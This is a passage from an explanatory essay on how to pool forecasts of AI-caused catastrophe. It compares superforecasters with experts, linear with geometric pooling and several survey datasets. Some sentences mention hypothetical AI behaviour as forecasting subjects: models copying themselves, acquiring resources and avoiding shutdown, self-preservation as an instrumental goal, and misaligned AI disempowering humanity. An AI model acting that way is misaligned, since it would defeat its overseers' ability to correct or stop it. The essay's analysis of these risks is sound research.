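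Experts have made large mistakes too. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and many of them concern closely related abilities, so the review is weaker evidence than a tournament with fixed questions. The review also found that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

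A forecaster's record on AI can look good or bad depending on which questions the analyst includes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%, but whose median for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

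Superforecasters have since revised their views more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's eighth round, from April and May 2026. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 in nine months, to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20, to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and experts expect this by 2030. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as a system that outperforms highly skilled professionals on nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming they agree before 2100, the superforecasters' median forecast is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

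The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate dates from 2022, when the two groups differed substantially about the pace of AI. They no longer differ much. If the superforecasters gave such a low figure partly because they expected slow progress, they would presumably give a higher one today. A policymaker who trusts superforecasters should want their current estimate before giving full weight to the old one.

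In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that forecasting techniques that work in every other field seem to fail for AI. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. According to Alexander, AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, yet they underestimate AI progress too. If general accuracy were enough to justify trusting a forecaster about AI risk, policymakers should trust these systems as much as superforecasters.

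### Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to catastrophe?

A forecast of catastrophe combines a view about how fast AI will improve with a view about how dangerous it would be at that speed. With two possible speeds,

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe, if slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe, if rapid)

Benchmark questions test only the forecasts of how fast AI will progress. The LEAP experts' medians for 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts these medians and moves 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should raise their overall estimate by 1.6 percentage points (0.2 × 8).

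The effect would be smaller for someone who thinks even rapid progress is fairly safe. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.2% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%. If the sceptic learns that the chance of rapid progress is 50%, the overall risk rises to 0.6%, still far below 3%. Superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are therefore a reason to raise their risk estimates, but not necessarily as far as the experts'.

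The tournament gives little sign that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. A weighted average can differ from a plain average only if the weights are correlated with the forecasts, so weighting individual participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions should leave the linear pool roughly unchanged. The pooled estimate would fall towards 0.38% only if the analyst gave superforecasters as a group extra weight for their record before the tournament.

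Short-range questions may also fail to separate people who disagree about the long run. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give a benchmark result a 60% chance, we can't use the outcome to decide whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

Another problem is that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within about two years, while the extinction question covered 78 years. Success on short-term questions may depend on following the news closely and knowing how often things stay the same, which would help much less with events in 2080. Hanea and Nane advise asking seed questions in exactly the same form as the questions of interest, because there is no reason to assume skill at one task carries over to another.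 They cite two studies in which the experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depend on each other. Forecasting AI risk requires both skills, because the forecasts depend on how danger changes with capability.

A track record on extinction itself would be nearly useless. Suppose we give the 3% and 0.38% forecasts equal weight and humanity survives AI until 2100. Bayes' rule would raise the weight on the 0.38% forecast only to 0.9962/(0.9962 + 0.97), or 50.7%, because both forecasts made survival very likely. To favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, we would need to see about 113 independent events, each with the same two forecasts, all fail to happen.

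### Choosing a different record

An analyst could respond by using forecasts about AI progress to set the weights, accepting that the match is imperfect. The rival-model approach changes each group's weight in proportion to the probability that group gave to what happened. If the groups start with equal weights, the four AI outcomes in the tournament favour the experts by 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1 using the unrounded figures, which leaves the superforecasters with 1.5% of the weight.

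That calculation treats the four outcomes as separate evidence, although all of them may reflect the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as one piece of evidence and use their typical ratio of 2.8 to 1, the superforecasters keep 26% of the weight.

| Record used to set the weights | Weight on superforecasters | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tournaments, treated as decisive | 100% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
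| All 38 resolved questions, treated as a tie | 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Four AI outcomes, counted as one surprise | 26% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Four AI outcomes, counted separately | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

Switching from the superforecasters' general record to the AI record multiplies the estimate by about five to eight, even though no one has changed their forecast of extinction. The two middle rows seem the most defensible, because the first relies on short-term questions that were mostly about other subjects, and the last counts one surprise four times. But even the middle rows depend on the assumption that skill at forecasting benchmarks or climate technology carries over to forecasting extinction, and the tournament found no evidence for that.

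A somewhat better test will come in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Starting from equal weights, a "yes" would reduce the superforecasters' weight to 10% and raise the linear pool from 1.7% to 2.7%. A "no" would increase their weight only to 52% and lower the pool to 1.6%, because both groups thought "no" was far more likely.

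## What the experts' disagreement consists of

Two earlier examples both used forecasts of 1% and 50% but had different right answers. The answer was 25.5% when the forecasts described two urns and 8.3% when they came from two experts with opposing findings. The right pooling method therefore depends on why forecasters disagree, and there is some evidence about why they disagree on AI risk.

### The cost of choosing the wrong method

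Tammet and colleagues simulated several ways two sources might arrive at their forecasts. In one simulation, linear pooling is exact because only one of the two forecasts applies, as when a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. In another, the sources share a prior and see independent evidence, so the exact method is to multiply their odds and count the prior once. In a third, they see independent evidence but report twice the log-odds it justifies, which makes geometric pooling exact.

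The simulations measured errors with a betting game. In each round, a gambler splits all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. Each bit lost halves the gambler's money relative to that of someone who bets on the true probability.

| How the forecasts arise | Loss from linear pooling | Loss from geometric pooling | Loss from multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
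| Only one forecast applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, common prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

*Losses in bits per round.*

A loss of 0.089 bits per round leaves the gambler with 54% as much money as the better-informed gambler after ten rounds and about 1/478 as much after a hundred. In the units of the earlier tests, the loss is 0.062, about twice the difference between the linear and geometric pools on Metaculus. A gambler who ignored both sources and always said 50% would do better than one who multiplied the odds when only one forecast applied, so multiplying them is a worse mistake than it appears from the table.

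Geometric pooling seems a safe compromise here because it loses only 0.002 bits if linear pooling is right, but no method is a safe default when forecasts are as far apart as those of FRI's concerned and sceptical groups. Those groups forecast 20% and 0.12%, which linear pooling combines into 10.06% and geometric pooling into 1.7%. If 10.06% is right, using 1.7% loses 0.14 bits, and if 1.7% is right, using 10.06% loses 0.08. If the groups had instead started from a common prior of 1% and found independent evidence, the right answer would be 2.9%.

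### Two attempts to close the gap

FRI's 2022 tournament gave participants a good opportunity to share what they knew. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined separate groups for experts and superforecasters. The organisers later merged the groups, and participants debated again and revised their forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

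The participants' disagreement would be surprising if they were ideal reasoners who differed only in their evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann about rational people who start with the same prior. If their current probabilities are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. People don't even have to exchange their evidence, because they can infer something about it from one another's forecasts. Lasting disagreement therefore means that people have different priors, reason imperfectly or don't know one another's views. The last was partly true in the tournament, where the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

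Participants in the tournament also gave AI only part of their attention. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. FRI therefore ran a second project on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

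The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum, and pairs from opposite sides met by video every two weeks to summarize each other's views. They were forecasting the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

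| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Even the 8% figure overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

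Misunderstanding probably explains little of the remaining gap, because in a final survey each side summarized the other's arguments fairly well. But the sceptics left out one notable argument when they described the concerned group's position, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out. The concerned group had argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, whereas the sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for it to die out.

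Stubbornness may explain more of the disagreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. So failure to converge is common in other fields too, and doesn't by itself show that a disagreement is unusually deep.

### What the two sides disagree about

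Participants in the FRI project looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds, and they and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair from opposite sides, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

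This 5% is weaker evidence of a deep disagreement than it seems. People should expect their forecast to stay the same on average as new evidence comes in, so a sceptic at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher. Any single question about the next few years would therefore look unimportant to the sceptics, whatever the source of the disagreement.

Their reactions to particular events are more informative. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people want). If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 2%, as if the event were evidence of about 16 to 1 against catastrophe. The sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts. Ten participants said that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would raise the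 risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference.

People who share a model of the world but have different information should agree about what a new event would imply. These participants often didn't, which suggests they have different models. Genest's argument for geometric pooling requires such agreement, so it doesn't apply to them.

The two sides also trusted different people. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030, while for the concerned group it was whether several alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the second question said the answer wouldn't affect their forecasts. Learning the other side's opinions won't make people converge if they don't treat those opinions as evidence.

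The groups hardly differed on some large questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

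Much of the disagreement seems to come from different starting assumptions. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group reasoned that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Both patterns are real, and the groups disagree about which one AI will follow.

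*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a larger study of public arguments, found something similar. It used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, and compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in 9,182 pairs. The aim was to find root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were settled. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about what will happen, and only 19% about current facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and broadly agreed about current technology, but disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually and whether people could recover from its failures.

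That study is only suggestive, because language models classified the disagreements and podcast guests may not state their real reasons. A belief about causes can also rest on evidence the speaker never mentions. Still, the findings are broadly consistent with those of FRI's project, which used very different methods.

### Experts who don't know the arguments

Some disagreement among AI researchers may simply reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI training or experience, about 10% of those invited. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Field also asked about an idea central to the case for worrying about AI, instrumental convergence, which holds that intelligent systems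 will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew the idea were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than rejection of it. If so, these researchers have unequal evidence, and linear pooling would give too much influence to the uninformed ones.

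But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The effect may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which could also produce a correlation. Field also gave respondents short passages to read, some arguing that AI is dangerous, and found no significant change in their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but FRI's sceptics remained sceptical after reading much longer versions of the case for concern and spending weeks arguing with its supporters. In the 2023 Expert Survey, respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median as everyone else.

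### Why this favours averaging probabilities

If two experts disagree only because they have seen different evidence, sharing it should make them agree. In the earlier example, the experts who gave 50% and 1% would both move to 8.3%. FRI's participants shared evidence for eight weeks, and 92% of the gap in log-odds remained. Most of their disagreement must therefore come from something hard to share, such as a prior or a model of how the world works.

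A policymaker is then like someone who doesn't know which urn a ball will come from. The sceptics' forecast may be about right if AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, while the concerned group's may be if AI is more like the arrival of a more capable species. The pooled probability should be an average of the two forecasts, weighted by the chance that each view is correct. Nothing in the project shows that this chance is 50%. FRI recruited 11 people for each side because it wanted a balanced debate.

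Most of the reason for extremizing also disappears, because these forecasters have little separate evidence to combine. Tammet and colleagues found that even when two simulated sources each had an observation of their own in addition to a shared one, the best single extremizing factor was only 1.2. Even that factor lost 0.044 bits per round, because the right correction changed between rounds.

Eight weeks of debate may be too short to pass on what someone has learned from years of building AI systems, so some evidence could have stayed private. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the advances that later occurred, which suggests they knew something useful about the pace of progress. But FRI's two groups already agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100. Knowing about the pace of progress would do less to explain why they disagreed about what such AI would do.

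How FRI selected the sceptics is a more serious problem. It chose people who had already taken part in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%. Anyone who was sceptical because they hadn't heard the arguments might have changed their mind by then and been left out. The results therefore describe people who still disagree after hearing the arguments better than they describe the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey, some of whom may have missed important arguments.

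Biased reasoning could also keep people from agreeing. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-range questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. If both sides exaggerated equally, that would favour geometric pooling, but the tournament's evidence of exaggeration mostly concerns the worried side. In a simulation where one source doubled its log-odds and the other halved them, linear and geometric pooling with equal weights both lost at least 0.085 bits per round. Giving the two sources different weights fixed this, but choosing those weights requires knowing who exaggerates and by how much.

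### Forecasters who already hedge

The urn comparison assumes that each forecast comes from a single model, but careful forecasters usually consider more than one. A sceptic may think AI is probably harmless, allow some chance that the concerned group is right, and report a figure that combines the two possibilities. If everyone does this, their forecasts are all imperfect attempts to weigh the same possibilities, which makes averaging log-odds more attractive. The tests on Metaculus support this, because geometric pooling scored better there than linear pooling, and Metaculus users presumably hedge too.

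FRI's sceptics can't have given the concerned group's view much weight, though. That view puts the risk at 20%, so anyone who gave it a 5% chance of being right would have to forecast at least 1%. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% is consistent with giving it at most a 0.6% chance (0.12 ÷ 20). They may have good reasons for such confidence, but a policymaker who lacks those reasons needn't adopt it.

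Hedging also doesn't change the linear pool. Suppose both groups accept that the risk is 30% if AI is hard to control and 0.01% if it is easy to control. A forecast of 20% then implies a 66.7% chance that AI is hard to control, and a forecast of 0.12% implies a 0.37% chance. The linear pool of those two chances is 33.5%, which implies an overall risk of 10.06%, the same as the linear pool of the original forecasts. The geometric pool of the two chances is 7.9%, which implies an overall risk of 2.4%.

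So hedging alone can't settle which method to use, because the same question arises about the models. If the groups have separate evidence about whether AI is hard to control, averaging log-odds makes better use of it. If they have the same evidence but different priors, the case for linear pooling remains. FRI's results make different priors the more likely explanation for its own participants. This is much less clear for a broad survey of researchers who haven't discussed their evidence with each other.

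### Data that would help

Surveys could ask respondents separately how likely each model is and how high the risk would be if it were true. If respondents agreed about the risk under each model but disagreed about which model was right, analysts could pool only the probabilities of the models and ask what evidence they were based on. If respondents disagreed about the risk even under the same model, one sceptical and one concerned view would be too few to describe the dispute.

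Researchers could test the effect of evidence more directly by giving a random half of a large panel several weeks of material and discussion, recording everyone's forecasts before and after, and measuring how much the gap narrowed. A large reduction would suggest that people had been missing evidence, and would strengthen the case for pooling log-odds when forecasters haven't shared their evidence. Little change would be more consistent with rival models or different priors. Field's reading test was a small version of this experiment, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

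The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people how they would react to one event at a time, so its project can't show whether a series of surprises would bring the groups closer, which would also be useful to know. FRI is also exploring a measure it calls "counterpart credences", which estimates how far one side would move if the other were right about how likely an event is.

Now that superforecasters expect faster progress, repeating the project would help show how much of the original gap was about timing. Most of the project's short-term questions will resolve by 2030 and show which side forecast them better, but FRI leaves open how much the results should affect trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100.

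## How far the pooled risk moves on real survey data

On real AI risk surveys, switching from linear to geometric pooling lowers the pooled risk estimate by between about a tenth and about nine-tenths. The table covers the 2023 Expert Survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) tournament and two other surveys. In one, from February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. For the other, in 2022, a health economist, Froolow, surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The table also includes the final medians of FRI's concerned and sceptical groups, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

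Each person has equal weight, except in the rows for group medians, where each group has equal weight. The last column shows the geometric pool moved away from 50% by a factor of 1.5. Ranges and figures marked "about" are estimates from published statistics.

| Survey and event | Median | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders: extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | about 30% | about 22% |
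| 2023 Expert Survey, basic wording: extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 3–9% | 0.5–3% |
| Tournament, group medians: AI catastrophe by 2100 | – | 7.1% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Tournament, group medians: AI extinction by 2100 | – | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| Concerned and sceptical groups, medians: existential catastrophe by 2100 | – | 10.1% | 1.7% | 0.23% |
| Froolow's survey: catastrophe from out-of-control AI | – | 17.3% | 2.3% | 0.36% |
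| Tournament, individual answers: AI extinction by 2100 | 1.0% | 3.5–8.9% | 0.43% | 0.03% |

The pooling method matters most when a panel includes very low answers. None of the safety leaders answered below 5%, so their answers are fairly close together in log-odds and the two pools differ by only about four percentage points. In the tournament, the lowest nonzero answer was about 1 in 100 billion.

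The estimates differ even more between surveys. The geometric pools range from 0.43% to about 30%, a factor of 70, because both the events and the respondents differ. Choosing the safety leaders over the tournament therefore changes the estimate more than any switch between linear and geometric pooling would.

Extremizing lowers every figure in the table only because the baseline is 50%. With a baseline of 0.1%, the tournament's pooled group medians for extinction would rise from 1.1% to 3.5% instead of falling to 0.11%.

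### The researchers' survey

On the basic wording of the 2023 extinction question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean, or linear pool, of 16.2%. At least half the respondents answered 5% or less, so the lower half contributes at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The upper half therefore averaged at least 27.4%, which is (16.2 − 2.5)/0.5. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the standard error of the mean is only 0.6 points, too small to explain the gap between median and mean.

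The wording of the question also affected the means differently from the medians. The wording about loss of control doubled the median but raised the mean only from 16.2% to 19.4%. The 100-year limit, which left the median unchanged, lowered the mean by 1.8 points to 14.4%. This is weak evidence that some respondents took the deadline into account, because the difference is less than twice its standard error.

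Nobody seems to have published a geometric pool of these answers. A rough estimate is possible using an invented distribution that matches the published statistics:

| Answer | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

This distribution has a mean of 16.2%, a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points. In it, 45% of people answer 10% or more, compared with 41% to 51% in the survey, depending on the wording. Its geometric pool is 8.7% if we drop the zeros, 5.7% if we replace them with 0.1%, and 2.9% if we replace them with one in a million.

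The geometric pool depends heavily on the share of zeros, which is a guess. If 20% of people answered 0% and only 5% answered 1%, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric pool could be anywhere from 1.2% to 11%. Zeros may well be common, since 36% of respondents gave 0% to extremely good outcomes, extremely bad ones or both when asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. Calculating an exact geometric pool would require the individual answers, and the result would mean little unless the analyst also reported how many were zero.

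The median also failed to reflect a change in answers to the long-run question. It was 5% in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, so someone using the linear pool would have cut their estimate by about a third. The share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%.

The same question also produced a lower mean (9%) than the direct questions about extinction (14% to 19%), although "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, which made them think about the good and neutral ones too. If so, the question's format changed the linear pool by more than most respondents' expertise did.

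AI Impacts faces the same choice between means and medians when it combines forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. Its article *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates switching to medians as having a high impact on the aggregate forecast, with very low confidence that it would be an improvement. The article rates confidence in a simpler change, showing the range of responses, as very high.

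### Individual answers in the tournament

The choice of method seems to matter little for the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, because pooling the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians gives 1.7% or 1.1%, depending on the method. But pooling only the medians leaves out the disagreement within each group.

*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* instead analyses the individual answers of 163 superforecasters and experts of all kinds. It converts each answer to an annual risk and drops seven answers of exactly zero. The median annual risk is 0.0129%, which compounds to 1.0% over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. The mean is 0.120% a year, which compounds to 8.9% over the same period, and the geometric pool is 0.00548% a year, which compounds to 0.43%.

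Compounding makes the 8.9% figure somewhat too high. The true linear pool could be as low as 3.5%, but it is still at least eight times the geometric pool. With group medians the ratio was only 1.6, because taking each group's median first removes the extreme answers, which are the ones the two methods treat differently.

Linear and geometric pooling give very different results when answers are far apart. The 5th percentile of the non-zero answers was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. A linear pool of just those two answers is 18.5%, while a geometric pool is 0.07%, about 250 times lower.

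The deadline matters too, because the two groups disagreed much more about the near future:

| Deadline for AI extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Ratio of pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.010% | 0.0014% | 7.1 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.57% | 0.18% | 3.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.6 |

The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. The choice of pooling method therefore matters more to a government deciding what to do in the next few years than to one planning for the century. The near-term figures are also the hardest to take literally. Few people can tell whether they think a risk is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand, and a geometric pool treats that difference as equal to the one between 1% and 9%.

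### What to do with zeros

As the earlier example of a single 0% showed, a geometric pool depends on the number that replaces a zero. In the tournament, only 4% of the answers were zeros, but the choice can still change the pool more than twofold:

| Treatment of the tournament's seven zeros | Geometric pool |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.43% |
| Set to 0.1% | 0.40% |
| Set to one in a million | 0.30% |
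| Set to 1 in 100 billion, about the lowest other answer | 0.18% |

*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* drops the answers of 0% as nonsensical. In a geometric pool, this has the same effect as assuming that the people who gave them agreed with everyone else's pooled answer, though they presumably meant that the risk was very low. The dropped answers also came mostly from superforecasters (six of the seven). Linear pooling needs no special treatment for zeros, since including them lowers the pooled risk by only about 4%.

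Replacing zeros with a fixed number can reverse the order of people's opinions. Froolow changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, so a respondent who wrote 0.1% was treated as giving a lower risk estimate than one who wrote 0%. Froolow acknowledged this and judged that it made no material difference to the main results. The order is preserved only if the replacement is no higher than the lowest non-zero answer. In the tournament, the last row of the table is the one that meets this condition, and in that row seven people more than halve the pooled estimate.

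Some forecasters limit the extremes at both ends instead. One commenter on Froolow's work suggested raising every answer below the 5th percentile to that level and lowering every answer above the 95th to that one. The forecasting group Samotsvety once dropped the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts before taking the geometric mean. Both methods prevent one careless answer from dominating, but the more answers an analyst trims, the closer the result gets to the median. Both also raise or remove the strongest sceptics' answers on the assumption that they are careless, but a policymaker would most like to know whether that assumption is true.

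The best approach is probably to ask people who enter 0% a follow-up question, such as "less than 1 in how many?" This would have its own framing effects, but only on people who had already put the risk near zero. For surveys that have already closed, the analyst should report the geometric pool under at least two replacement values for the zeros.

### Annual risks and century risks

Analysts often convert risks to annual rates so that they can compare forecasts with different deadlines. Whether they pool before or after converting affects the result for both geometric and linear pools. If one expert puts the risk at 0.1% every year and another puts it at 1%, the corresponding risks over a century are 9.5% and 63.4%.

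| | Pool annual risks, then convert | Convert to a century, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 42% | 36% |
| Geometric pool | 27% | 30% |

Converting annual risks to century risks before pooling lowers the linear pool but raises the geometric one. Century risk can't exceed 100%, so it rises less than proportionally with annual risk, and averaging the annual risks first overstates the average century risk. The geometric pool rises because the odds of the higher risk grow 171-fold over the century, while those of the lower risk grow only 105-fold. The choice between linear and geometric pooling changes the pooled century risk by 15 percentage points if we pool annual risks, but by only about 6 if we pool century risks.

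This is why the tournament's linear pool of 8.9% is too high. The largest individual answer was 3.19% a year, which compounds to 92% by 2100, or 29 times the annual risk. The multiple is larger for lower answers, up to 78. The average of the individual risks by 2100 must therefore be at least 29 times the average annual risk of 0.120%, or 3.5%. Pooling before or after compounding makes little difference to the median or the geometric pool, because most of the answers are so small that compounding barely affects them.

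Annual rates also assume a constant risk, which the tournament's participants did not expect. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%. A constant risk at that rate would come to about 0.001% by 2100, but their median for 2100 was 0.38%. When people have answered about a particular deadline, it is safer to pool those answers directly and convert to an annual rate only if a decision requires one.

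### Pooling a chain of steps

Froolow's survey shows that the order of operations can matter even more when a forecast has several parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had split the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe into six steps, including whether people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, whether aligning them will be hard, and whether misaligned ones will gain enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, gives the overall risk. Froolow asked respondents for a probability for each step in a similar model.

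Froolow then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric pool of the 5,000 results was 1.6%, and their average was 9.7%. Froolow used the 1.6% as the headline estimate but put more emphasis on the distribution. About half the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher, so Froolow argued that we probably live in a low-risk world and should try to find out whether we do.

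The same survey can produce very different figures:

| How the answers are combined | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Pool each step geometrically, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Mix different people's steps at random, then average | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool geometrically | 2.3% |
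| Mix different people's steps at random, then pool geometrically | 1.6% |

Geometric pooling gives both the highest and the lowest figure, depending on whether it is applied before or after the six steps are multiplied. When most people put a step above 50%, pooling their answers geometrically tends to give an estimate above the average, and multiplying six such estimates gives a high figure. Multiplying each person's six answers first gives mostly small products, and pooling those geometrically gives an estimate below their average.

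The main criticism of Froolow's method is that mixing people's answers treats each step as a separate disagreement. One critic imagined an optimist who gives each of six steps 10% and a pessimist who gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6%, because most chains include several of the optimist's low numbers. That would make sense if each person were equally likely to be right about any given step, regardless of who was right about the other steps. But if one person is more optimistic at every step, the likely reason is a general difference in how they see the world. Learning that the optimist was wrong about the first step should then make us trust the pessimist more about the rest.

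Froolow checked the correlations between respondents' answers to different steps and considered them small enough for the method to work. Comparing the mixed results with each person's own product is a better test. Using each person's own product nearly doubles the average, from 9.7% to 17.3%, and raises the geometric pool from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow accepted that mixing might be lowering the result by about half, although some of the difference comes from respondents who skipped questions.

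Another commenter objected to taking a geometric pool of the 5,000 results. If the results represent worlds we might be living in, the chance of catastrophe is their average, just as the chance of drawing a black ball from an unknown urn is the average over the possible urns. If they represent the opinions of well-informed peers, there is a case for a geometric pool, but of people's actual opinions, not random mixtures of them. So there are reasonable arguments for both 17.3% and 2.3%, but 1.6% is hard to justify on either view. The choice between 17.3% and 2.3% depends on why the respondents disagree, which we can't learn from a survey of 42 volunteers.

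A chain of steps may also be the wrong model. It leaves out other routes to disaster, and because every step has to happen, one low answer makes the total low. A model that listed several independent ways for AI to go wrong would be biased the other way, because one high answer would make the total high.

### When the sample matters more than the method

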